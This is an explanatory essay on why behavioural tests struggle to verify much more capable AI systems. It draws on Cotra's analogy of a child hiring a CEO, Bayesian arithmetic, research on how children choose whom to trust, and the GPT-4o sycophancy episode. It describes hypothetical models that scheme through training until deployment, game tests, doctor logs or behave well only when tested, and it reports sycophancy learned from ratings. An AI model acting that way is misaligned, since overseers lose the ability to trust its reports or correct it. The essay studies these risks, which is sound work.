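# Can an eight-year-old's test select a trustworthy adult? The limits of human oversight of much more capable AI systems

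## The eight-year-old who must hire a chief executive

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to keep AI systems serving the purposes of those who build and use them. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, judges what a system does, trains it on those judgements, or approves it for release. This is fairly easy when the overseer understands the task at least as well as the system does. For example, anybody can see that a picture of a dog should not be labelled "bicycle". Oversight gets hard when there is a large capability gap, meaning that the system is much better at the task than the overseer. The overseer can still watch what the system does, but often cannot tell a good strategy from a bad one, or honest service from pretence. Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. Researchers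 do not yet know how large a gap any of these methods can bridge.

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) compared the problem to a hiring decision. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and published the essay that September as a guest post on Cold Takes, the blog of her colleague Holden Karnofsky.

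### The candidates and the three tests

An eight-year-old's parents have left the child a company worth $1 trillion, and no adult whom the child can trust. The child must hire one. Whoever gets the job will run the company as chief executive, invest the fortune, and make the decisions that a parent would make, such as which school the child attends and when to go to the dentist. A great many people apply, for all sorts of reasons, because the prize is so large. The child sees no CVs and cannot ring a former employer. Everything the child learns about a candidate has to come from an interview or a work trial of the child's own design. (When Cotra retold the story in 2023 she let the child have references too, and thought they would not help much.)

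The applicants fall into three groups. Saints want to manage the estate well and look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants want to make the child happy now, or to satisfy the letter of the child's instructions, whatever happens later. Schemers have plans of their own and want the company's wealth and power to carry them out.

An eight-year-old might start by asking each candidate to explain their plans for investing the money, running the company over the next five years, and choosing the child's school. The child then hires the person whose explanation makes the most sense. But the child doesn't know which strategies are good, so a Sycophant can win with a terrible plan that sounds good to an eight-year-old, carry it out faithfully, and ruin the company. A Schemer gives whatever answer will get the job and drops the plan once the child stops checking.

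Or the child could work through a set of decisions, show how they would make each one, and pick the adult who decides most similarly. A Sycophant who passes this test will run the company as an eight-year-old would, and it will probably fail. A Schemer will copy the child's choices until the job is secure. A Saint who sees that the child has chosen badly and chooses differently is the candidate most likely to be rejected.

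The third test is a trial period. Several adults take turns running the company and the child's life for an extended time, and Cotra stipulates that none of them can seize control during the trial. The child then hires whoever did best, judged by how happy the child was or how much money reached the bank account. The child can judge only the results that an eight-year-old can see, even though this test seems the most objective because it relies on results rather than talk. A Sycophant can produce those visible results by sacrificing later ones, and a Schemer can produce them until the trial ends and then stop.

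Honesty can put a candidate at a disadvantage. In a 2023 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Cotra described a Saint who truthfully tells the child that the company had a bad quarter. A rival covers up an equally bad quarter and reports a profit. The child cannot tell whether the rival is managing the company better or lying, and so may well hire the rival. Running a very large company profitably is also difficult. If fooling the child is easier, a search for whoever appears to make the most money will tend to find people who are good at fooling children.

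By the time the child has grown up and noticed the mistake, there is a good chance that the money and any power to reverse the decision will be gone.

All three are behavioural tests, which examine what a candidate says and does but not how the candidate reaches decisions. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky names two reasons why good behaviour under such a test can be such weak evidence. The Lance Armstrong problem is that good behaviour and the mere appearance of it look the same from outside, as they did when the cyclist seemed unusually clean for years while hiding his doping. The King Lear problem is that how people act while you have power over them is a poor guide to how they will act once they have power over you. The trial period has this second problem, because a child would be foolish to hold a trial in which the candidate could simply take the company,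 but a trial without that risk cannot show what the candidate would do given the chance.

### How hiring stands for training

In the analogy the child is a person who is trying to train a powerful AI model, and the hiring process is the training.

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say, or a coded piece of text), multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and puts out another list. Adjustable numbers, the weights, fix how strongly each part of the network affects the next, and a large model has billions of them. Nobody writes these in by hand. They start at random, which makes the model useless, and then a procedure by the name of stochastic gradient descent improves them. It goes like this:

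1. Give the model some examples of the task and score its output.
2. For every weight, calculate how the score would change if that weight were slightly larger and all the others stayed the same.
3. Move every weight a small step in the direction that raises the score.
4. Repeat with fresh examples, millions or billions of times.

In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* + η × ∂*R*/∂*w*. Here *R* is the score, ∂*R*/∂*w* is the rate at which the score changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The full list of those rates is the gradient. In *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, Cotra compares the calculation to trying every possible small change at once.

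The procedure raises the model's score but doesn't reveal how the model gets it. Her example is a made-up class of objects called "thneebs". Every thneeb the model sees in training has the same shape and is also red. Given an object with the right shape in another colour and a red object with the wrong shape, most people would pick the first as the thneeb, but neural networks usually pick the red one. A network that goes by colour still scores perfectly on the training images, so further training has nothing to correct. Technically, no error has occurred, because both rules fit the evidence, but the network has learned the one the programmers did not have in mind.

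For tasks with no answer key, the score can come from people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters score highly. The raters see a small fraction of its outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their scores and supplies scores for the rest. Gradient descent adjusts the main model to raise the predicted scores. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggested that people might look at one plan in 10,000 and that this could still be enough to teach a model what its raters like.

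Cotra's supplement lists three kinds of signal that could train a very capable model, and they correspond fairly well to what the child tried. Developers can reward the model for doing what a human would do, as in the child's comparison of decisions, for doing what a human would approve of, as in the choice between plans, or for doing what works in practice, as in the trial period. Imitation alone yields no insight that a person could not have had, although it may yield a lot of work very fast. Training on approval can go beyond that, and training on results can go further still, to strategies that people could neither have invented nor recognised as good on sight. So the signals that produce the most capable models also give the overseer the least basis for judging them.

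One type of bad candidate, the Sycophant, would be a model that pursues only human approval. Cotra imagines a financial adviser model that earns high scores when its customers make money, and learns to put their money into Ponzi schemes because the apparent returns are so high. In a comment on the forum version of the essay, she explained that she thinks of Sycophants as the product of naive training on human feedback, where the problem is the score itself.

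To see how a Schemer model could arise, suppose developers train a model to design drugs. Early on, a better grasp of chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so training might happen to produce a model that wants to understand these subjects. As the model becomes more capable, it comes to understand that it is being trained and what its trainers hope for. It can then work out that if it openly pursued its curiosity, the trainers would notice and train the curiosity away. From then on it designs drugs exactly as a Saint would, until it has been released and nobody can correct it. Each step is a conjecture, and Cotra offers the story only as an illustration of what could happen.

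Punishing the bad behaviour you catch may not solve this. On the podcast, Cotra described a coding model that copies the answers to its tests into its program on Wednesday and gets a good score. On Thursday the trainers find out and give that behaviour a bad score, and on Friday the model writes proper code. It may have become honest or just more careful. If it also doctored some financial logs on Wednesday and nobody noticed, it learned from Thursday's correction that people check test files but not logs. Researchers have different intuitions about how much this matters. Some think one undetected lie in 10,000 is enough to give the liar an edge over the honest model. Others compare it to raising a child, who sometimes gets away with eating the sweets and still grows up believing that it's wrong to go behind people's backs. Cotra said in 2023 that there was little experimental work to settle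 the question.

### Why a strategy is harder to check than an answer

An eight-year-old who hears that 17 times 23 is 391 can check it with a pencil or a calculator, without knowing anything about the person who said it. A five-year plan for a company is harder to check, even for most adults.

The child has to hire somebody this month, but the results of a chief executive's decisions can take years to appear. A takeover can make the company's accounts look good for two years and ruin it in the sixth. Training has the same difficulty, because the score has to be given during training. A Ponzi scheme is the clearest case, since it looks like an excellent investment until it collapses, and any score given before then rewards it.

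No one sees how the company would have done under a different manager or strategy, either. If profits rise by 5% under one candidate, perhaps a better manager would have raised them by 15%, or perhaps the whole market rose by 10% and this one did harm. A sum can be wrong on its own, but a strategy is good or bad compared with what else the same person could have done at the time, and none of those alternatives happened.

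That leaves the candidate's reasons, but judging them takes the skill that the child lacks and is hiring for, such as telling a sound argument about capital allocation from an unsound one. Experts can be in this position too. On 80,000 Hours, Cotra gave the example of go and chess players who copy moves from far stronger programs, such as pushing pawns early, without knowing why those moves are good. But a game's result is known within hours, so the players can trust a program's record without understanding its moves. The child can't judge a company's long-term strategy this way, because the results come too late to be useful.

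Cotra herself raises a serious counterargument, that recognising good work is usually easier than producing it. Many people can tell a world-class athlete or chef from a talented amateur, even though they are worse than the amateur themselves. This is true, and it is a large part of why training on human approval works at all. But a race or a dinner is finished when people judge it. When the quality of work depends mostly on consequences that have yet to arrive, the advantage of judging over producing is probably much smaller.

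One partial remedy, a more formal version of the child's first test, is to reward plans instead of outcomes. A model scored on what seems to have happened can raise its score with a fake bank account, but it can hardly propose opening one in a plan that someone will read. On the podcast, Cotra sketched a version in which one model proposes plans and another, supervised separately, carries out whatever the first proposes. This approach rules out every good strategy that the model cannot explain to its overseer. Cotra thought developers might be able to accept that restriction for a long time, but that it would eventually make their systems less competitive.

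### What a passed test is worth

To see how much the child should learn from a candidate passing, suppose that 20% of the applicants are Saints, 50% are Sycophants and 30% are Schemers, and that Saints pass the test 95% of the time, Sycophants 90% and Schemers 95%. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit a test that capable adults can easily see through.

To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each group's share of the pool by its pass rate, then divide by the total. The products are 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 for Saints, 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 for Sycophants, and 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 for Schemers. The total is 0.925, so the chance that a candidate who has passed is a Saint is 0.19 / 0.925, or about 20.5%, up from 20% before the test.

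The obvious response is to test more. The figures below assume that the tests are independent, meaning that for a candidate of a given type, the result of one has no bearing on the next.

| Tests passed in a row | Saint | Sycophant | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 48.6% | 30.8% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 36.8% | 37.9% |
| 100 | 39.8% | 0.4% | 59.7% |

Ten passes in a row raise the chance that the candidate is a Saint to about 25%, and the chance of a Schemer to about 38%. A Schemer is now the most likely hire, whereas before the testing it was a Sycophant. Repeating the test only screens out Sycophants, and does so slowly. Saints and Schemers pass equally often, so there are still two Saints for every three Schemers after any number of tests, and the chance of a Saint can never exceed 40%.

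If Saints passed a test 95% of the time and the other two types passed only 20% of the time, one pass would raise the chance that a candidate is a Saint from 20% to 54%, and a second would raise it to 85%. The size of the increase depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a Saint passes than the alternative does. The child's test has a ratio of exactly 1 between Saint and Schemer, so repeating it doesn't help the child tell them apart.

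Even the 25% is generous, because real tests are seldom independent. A Sycophant who can charm the child in one test can do it in another, and if exactly the same people pass every time, the child learns no more from ten tests than from one. The same problem arises in assessing actual AI systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a developer's argument that its models were not yet able to scheme. The reviewers considered putting likelihood ratios on the evidence but gave none in their main text, because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

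The same rule can give very reassuring answers if one assumes an adversary that is easier to catch. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through a naive case in which a bad AI misbehaves on a fixed 1% of inputs, whether or not anyone is watching. If the odds that the AI is bad start out even, about a thousand tests without a slip bring them below 1 in 20,000. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the AI misbehaves as often in tests as elsewhere. If a bad AI recognises tests and always behaves well in them, a thousand clean results leave the odds unchanged.

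A clean record can be weak evidence even when the candidate isn't trying to game the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 trials with one that does so once in 2,000. A run of 520 trials with no harmful outputs favours the safer model by only about 1.3 to 1.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the child's difficulty as a theorem. Two hypotheses about what a model is like are equivalent under a test if they give every possible set of test results the same probability, so no rule that uses only the results can tell them apart. If the model's behaviour may depend on any signal that distinguishes testing from ordinary use, a trustworthy model always has an equivalent that behaves identically in the test and differently outside it. Passing therefore shows that a model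 belongs to a class whose members all comply under test conditions, but not which member it is. The result depends on assumptions about how flexible the model is and what the tester can observe. Santos-Grueiro also points out that tests remain useful, because a failure reveals a fault and a pass rules out every model that would have failed.

So a useful test must be one that the wrong candidates fail more often than the right ones. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) proposes testing models in situations where behaving well has a downside for them, such as when honesty is embarrassing, because a model can correctly say that lying is wrong and still lie when the truth would hurt it. The child would arrange a bad quarter for the company and see which candidates admit to it. That should work quite well on Sycophants, who want approval and could lose some by admitting it. It should work less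 well on Schemers, who would accept a little embarrassment to get a trillion dollars. The child would also have to know already, from some other source, that the quarter was bad.

### Who is in the pool

Cotra says plainly that this is "not a perfect analogy" and that its purpose is to convey some intuitions. One obvious gap is that developers shape a model step by step, where the child picks among finished adults. She also lists the points on which people who are more optimistic about alignment disagree with the pessimists:

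- Advanced models may have no long-term goals at all and work more like tools or out of habit, in which case Saint, Sycophant and Schemer are too human a set of categories.
- The model that simply answers every question honestly may be the easiest one for training to find, so that rewarding honesty where people can check it also produces honesty where they can't.
- Developers can reward models for reporting on one another.
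- Weaker systems will give researchers plenty of practice on similar problems before the dangerous ones arrive.
- People are unlikely to train or deploy a model that has a significant chance of being misaligned.

In the Bayesian example, the first two of these concern the pool of applicants rather than the quality of the test. If 95 of every 100 applicants were Saints, the child would nearly always hire well, even with the same useless test or by drawing a name from a hat. The pessimists' reply is also about the pool. A model with almost any goal of its own has a reason to play along during training, while relatively few sets of motives amount to a real interest in helping people. Cotra therefore thought it potentially a big problem that there may be many more ways to be a Schemer than to be a Saint, though she said she wished she understood this better. This seems to be the central question,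 and none of the behavioural tests available to the child would help answer it.

A reader of the forum version worried that even a Saint who is sincerely devoted to the child could do enormous damage if slightly wrong about the child's interests. A test for sincerity would let that candidate through.

Cold Takes suggests that the child might escape the problem by turning out to be a mind-reader, limiting what the new hire knows or is allowed to do, or having the candidates criticise each other. Cotra's position seems to have shifted a little. In 2021 she placed significant weight on the pessimistic side of these disputes. In an interview Rob Wiblin recorded for the same podcast in October 2025, she called herself "fairly optimistic" about using early powerful AI systems to manage the risks from the next generation, which would then do the same for the one after. She added that the window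 for this could be short, perhaps a year or less. By the time the interview came out, she had moved to METR, which tests what AI models can do.

### If the overseer were an ant

An eight-year-old will grow up, and already shares most of the relevant concepts with the adults, such as money, school, lying and being in charge. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, considers overseers with neither advantage. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, he imagines that ants have managed to align human beings with their interests. He leaves aside whether this could be done and whether the humans are sincere, so in Cotra's terms every candidate is a Saint. He asks whether the ants would get anything they could call a success by their own concepts, and answers with seven short memoirs by humans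 in the ants' service.

The first of these humans builds bridges for the colony and spears anteaters. A disease arrives and the ants die in large numbers, but nobody thinks to find out why, because research was never one of the tasks. In the second memoir, humans have more freedom and enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters to kill, raising them on enormous farms and releasing them next to the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot form the idea of an anteater farm.

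In each of the next three memoirs, the humans work under a different restriction and a fungus kills the ants. In one, they may study the world in their spare time but must go on acting for the ants as before, and they identify the fungus and do nothing. In another, they may only give information, and they can tell the ants where the food is but cannot explain infectious disease. In the third, they may act on their knowledge only in ways an ant would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal. This last restriction is close to the rule that a model may only carry out plans its overseer understands. It shows that such a rule can prevent useful actions when the model is far more capable than its overseer.

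In the sixth memoir, humans can do anything that leaves the Ant Hill, a sacred concept, unchanged. They fill other planets with laboratories for the protection of ants, who remain on Earth and have no idea what a planet is. In the seventh, a council tries to determine what ants would want if they understood physics, and concludes, after some controversy, that certain ants should travel at close to the speed of light. It isn't clear that there is a fact for the council to discover, because an ant that could understand the question would be very different from the ants that exist.

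A child overseer would struggle to find the Saint, but if the overseer were an ant, it would be hard to say what a Saint should do. Which comparison better fits people and future AI depends on the size of the gap, and Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers imagine a much smaller gap than the one between humans and ants. AI may end up only somewhat beyond us, at a level that a talented person could almost reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer sees little reason to be confident of this, and points out that after a century physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. He thinks we will more realistically face systems that are vastly superior to us in some respects and inferior in others. The same overseer might then be like an ant compared with the system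 in one field and like a competent adult in another, so the gap has to be measured task by task.

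## How real children choose whom to trust

Cotra's story about an imaginary eight-year-old depends on real children of that age being poor judges of adults. For about twenty years, psychologists have studied children's selective trust, which means believing some people rather than others for a reason. Their findings suggest that children judge adults better than the story assumes, at least when nobody is trying to deceive them.

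### Two speakers and an unfamiliar object

In the standard experiment, described in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005), a child watches a film of two strangers who each name three familiar objects. One stranger gets every name right, and the other gets them all wrong, for instance by calling a ball a shoe. The two then give different names for an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child which name is correct. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) recounts that four-year-olds preferred to ask the stranger who had been accurate and believed that stranger's answer, while three-year-olds showed no preference.

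Three-year-olds did prefer a speaker who knew the names to one who admitted not knowing them. The usual explanation is that three-year-olds understand ignorance but have trouble with the idea that somebody can believe something false. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) then made the task harder by letting both speakers make mistakes in some conditions. Three-year-olds trusted the more accurate speaker only if that speaker had made no mistakes, whereas four-year-olds kept track of who was wrong more often. The preference for more knowledgeable speakers has held up well since. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2020) pools 51 studies of children aged 3 to 6, and the average effect is medium to large.

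Five-year-olds in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) could judge how reliable a speaker was and apply that judgement to something she had said earlier. Two women each told the 42 children that a different strange object was the "Mido". The children then heard the women name familiar things, and one of them called a baby a car and an apple a house. When asked again for the Mido, 29 of the 42 (69%) chose the object that the reliable woman had pointed to, and 16 of those 29 gave her reliability as their reason. The children had heard the new word before they knew which woman was reliable, so their choice can't be explained by their paying more attention to the accurate speaker and remembering her words better.

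The method works because the child already knows as much as the speakers do about the objects in the first part, such as a ball, and can check their answers. The inaccurate speaker also makes no effort to hide the errors.

### When there is no record to go on

Children often have to learn about an unfamiliar subject from someone they don't know. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, studied whom they trust in this situation, first with 225 children aged 4 to 11 in and around Paris. One puppet said only that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which has to be true but teaches nothing. Another said that a dibleur is a bird. Children preferred to ask and believe the second puppet, and 98 of 114 called it the better explainer, although they had no evidence that it had ever been right. The preference did not change significantly with age, so an eight-year-old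 has probably not outgrown it. But when the informative puppet made plainly false claims, such as that a bird is a shoe, children switched to the other one.

In a second study, 159 children judged that the speaker who gave more detail knew more, even when the two speakers contradicted each other. This judgment is fairly reasonable, because people can more easily give a detailed account of something they know about, and each added detail gives listeners another chance to catch a false claim. But the second reason applies only when listeners can recognize false details. If none of them has seen a dibleur, a speaker can say it has a long yellow beak without being caught.

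Confidence has the same weakness. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that 96 four- and five-year-olds preferred to believe a confident speaker over a hesitant one. When the confident speaker had a record of mistakes, older children were more likely than younger ones to choose the hesitant, accurate speaker. Dolan (2025), in *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests*, reports research suggesting that by about 8, children can settle on a position between those of two equally confident people who disagree, but still follow the more confident person when confidence differs.

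Niceness also affects whom children learn from. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that young children expect nice people to be smart and knowledgeable people to be nice. In *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, Chinese children judged a truth-teller to be warmer and more competent than a boaster who had performed equally well. Adults did too, but the children favored the truth-teller more strongly on competence.

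However, children can doubt a person's promises and still believe her factual claims. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, Pesch and Koenig (2018) had a woman promise 75 three- and four-year-olds better art supplies if they waited. She either brought the supplies, came back with nothing, or said she had kept the best set for herself. She then left each child with a marshmallow and offered a second one for waiting. When she had brought the supplies, 72% of the children waited the full 15 minutes, compared with 40% when she had come back with nothing and 28% when she had said she kept the best set. But when she and another woman later disagreed about where an object was, her earlier behaviour made no significant difference to whether the children believed her. Ignoring that behaviour is sensible if she has no reason to lie about the object, but it is a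 poor policy if she does.

Children also judge strangers by their appearance. In 2009 John Antonakis and Olaf Dalgas showed children aged 5 to 13 pairs of photographs and asked which person they would choose as captain of their boat. Each pair showed the winner and the runner-up of a French parliamentary election, though the children did not know this. They picked the winner about 70% of the time, and adults who judged the candidates' faces for competence did about as well. Nothing in the study indicates that the winners would have made better captains, and the adults' similar results suggest that people don't grow out of judging competence by faces.

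### A stranger who knows your parents' names

In all but a few of these experiments the informant wants nothing from the child. Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, tried something closer to the case that worries parents. They ran two experiments in a Chinese kindergarten, each with 60 children aged 3 to 6. An assistant played with a child, took a phone call and left the room. A minute later a stranger came in, claimed to know the child's mother and father, and gave either their correct names or wrong ones. The stranger then invited the child to come out to a car to fetch a present. The stranger was a woman in one experiment and a man in the other. There were about 15 children in each group, and these are the shares who left the room:

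| Stranger | Child's age | Correct names | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3–4 | 69% | 57% |
| Woman | 5–6 | 47% | 7% |
| Man | 3–4 | 47% | 73% |
| Man | 5–6 | 27% | 7% |

Accuracy made no significant difference among 3- and 4-year-olds. Among 5- and 6-year-olds, it made a large difference with the woman. One child left with her when she got the names wrong, and seven did when she got them right. With the man, one child left when he got the names wrong and four did when he got them right. Those numbers are too small to show much on their own, but an earlier field study by Li and colleagues, whose design this study adapts, found the same pattern by age.

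The older children behaved as the laboratory work would predict, which protected them from a stranger who had not prepared but made them easier to lead away for one who had. A child can check whether an adult has the parents' names right, but a family friend and a kidnapper can both learn those names. In terms of Bayes' rule, knowing them has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two people the child most needs to tell apart. Mou and colleagues say that actual abductors often use correct details such as a child's name or the parents' jobs.

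Knowing a rule against leaving with strangers seemed to help. In the experiment with the man, all 34 refusers whose answers the researchers analysed had learned this rule from parents and teachers, compared with only 6 of the 23 children who left. That is a correlation, and older children are probably more likely both to know the rule and to refuse for other reasons. The setting may also have led more children to leave, because a child might reasonably take any adult inside the kindergarten for a member of staff. The researchers also mention that Chinese etiquette treats a direct refusal as rude.

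### Claims that suit the speaker

A child who can't rely on what a stranger knows needs some idea of what the stranger wants. From about five, children can take this into account if the conflict of interest is obvious. Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020) studied 64 children aged 4 to 8 from the Hai||om, a people of northern Namibia who until recently lived by hunting and gathering. One child saw which of two plastic balls held a sweet and placed a stick as a hint. A second child then chose a ball. In one version of the game the pair won or lost together, and in the other only one of them could have the sweet. Children went against the hint more often in the competitive version, at rates similar to those of Western children in earlier studies. *Epistemology for Beginners* suggests that wariness grows at around this age because children spend more time with other children, who are more likely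 than parents to deceive them in harmful ways.

This game makes the child's task easy, though, because the experimenter explained who stood to gain and checked that both players understood. The informants were also other children, and most children are biased towards trusting adults over their peers.

The most relevant evidence about eight-year-olds comes from *The Development of Cynicism* (Mills and Keil, 2005). Mills and Keil told children short stories and asked how much they believed a character's claim. In one story, a boy called Michael runs a race for a prize, the finish is unclear, and Michael says either that he won or that he lost. The study included 60 children in groups that averaged 6, 8 and 10 years old (Jarrett, *You would say that*, 2005). The 8- and 10-year-olds believed Michael more when he said he had lost. The 6-year-olds believed him more when he said he had won, apparently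 because they thought that wanting to win would make him win. Adults respond like the older children, but that finding comes from similar experiments rather than this one, according to Mixing Memory's *Cynical from a Young Age* (2006).

Cotra's child is just old enough to discount what people say in their own interest, but this doesn't help much in choosing among job applicants, because they all want the job. If the child discounts every candidate's promises by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change.

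Children seem to take longer to become sceptical of what people say about themselves. A 2008 review by Heyman describes her experiment with Cristine Legare, in which children aged 6 to 7 and 10 to 11 considered whether asking people if they are smart is a good way to find out. The older group was far more doubtful. An eight-year-old falls between the two groups and may well still think that asking adults if they are honest is a good way to find an honest one. Children also seem to trust their own judgement more than they should. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* (Elashi and Mills, 2015) reports two experiments with 88 children aged 7 to 10, in which children of every age rated themselves less prone to bias than other children.

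### Explaining a lie and catching one

Mills and Keil also told children that the character's claim was false and asked them to choose an explanation. Even the six-year-olds tended to call the claim a lie if it served the speaker and a mistake if it didn't. Only the oldest group, aged about 12, regularly accepted, as adults do, that the speaker might have sincerely misjudged the race because they wanted to win. A younger child may therefore watch for liars but miss an adviser who sincerely believes a self-serving claim.

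Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, gave children and adults the same task. A woman named Tracy said which of two cups hid a sticker, and she was wrong six times out of six. Both the 66 children, aged 4 to 7, and the 62 adults soon stopped believing her, and the children were, if anything, quicker. But the children ended up thinking her only a little less nice and a little less smart than they had at first. The adults rated her less nice and *more* smart as the game went on, and almost all of them concluded that she was giving wrong answers on purpose. Someone who picks the wrong cup every time must know where the sticker is. The adults seem to have realized this, while most of the children mistook a competent opponent for someone who was not very good at the game.

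In both experiments, the children had to explain a falsehood after someone had revealed the truth. That is much easier than spotting a falsehood from a plausible adult when no one else in the room knows the answer.

When someone wants a child's trust, the reliability of a cue probably depends on how much effort or sacrifice it requires from that person. Detail, confidence, a friendly manner and a few facts about the family require very little. A long record of right answers takes more work, and if the child picks the questions and knows the answers, it is good evidence that the informant is competent. It is much weaker evidence of goodwill, since a Schemer would build the same record. An admission that goes against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence of goodwill, unless it is so small that a Schemer would lose little by making it.

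Knowing that the other person gains from your mistake is better protection, because that knowledge comes from the situation and not from the informant's performance. The Hai||om children knew this because an experimenter told them how the game paid out. A stranger with a present in his car will not say what he stands to gain, and adults then have an advantage over children mainly because they are readier to suspect a hidden motive. The rule against leaving with strangers works however convincing the stranger is, so a child who follows it does not need to work out his motive. However, the child will also turn away a real friend of the family.

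## Human raters who rewarded the wrong behaviour

Many of the people who rate AI models know the subject they are rating, but they often lack the time or the means to check an answer. They then have to rely on much the same cues as the children did, such as detail, confidence and a friendly manner. Training a model on their ratings favours any behaviour that produces those cues, so a company can end up with Cotra's Sycophant even though nobody there wanted one.

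### An update that users liked

In April 2025 about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate feeling hungry and dizzy, and ChatGPT wrote them.

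OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

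Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects like maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model at length. Some of them said this one felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

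So OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against the impressions of a few testers. It went with the numbers, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was probably weaker evidence than it looked. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the same kind of rating had helped train the model. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them, whether its answers have improved or it has just become more agreeable. The testers' impressions were separate from these ratings, so they deserved more weight than a few vague complaints usually get.

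OpenAI watched the update for two days and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but not with mistakes they never discover, because a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer for years.

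The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good. The fault showed up within a weekend because flattery is easy to see once enough people encounter it. A wrong answer that looks right could stay in use for much longer.

### How a slight preference grows in training

Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can be enough for this to happen. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on preference data from Anthropic, another AI developer. Raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to score well on such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

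A small bias in raters' choices can have a large effect. Suppose that 55% of the time, raters prefer a reply that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects the user. Reward models usually convert such choices into scores by assuming that a reply scoring Δ points higher than another is chosen with probability 1 / (1 + e^−Δ). A 55% preference therefore gives the agreeable reply a lead of about 0.2 points.

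Training then pushes the model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best trade-off between the two is

new ratio of agreeable to corrective replies = old ratio × e^(Δ/β).

If half of the original model's replies were agreeable and β is 0.1, the new ratio of agreeable replies to others is e², or about 7.4 to 1, so 88% of the replies are agreeable. If β is 0.05, the share is 98%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how nearly indifferent raters can produce a model that almost always agrees. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in the preference data passes into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

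### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

Some months before the GPT-4o update, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this kind of training affects raters' accuracy. It used two tasks for which the researchers already had the right answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, hired online and mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each group judged answers to 250 questions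 from the model before and after reinforcement learning, without being told which version had produced them.

The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. In a pilot study for the programming task, raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests available.

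| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
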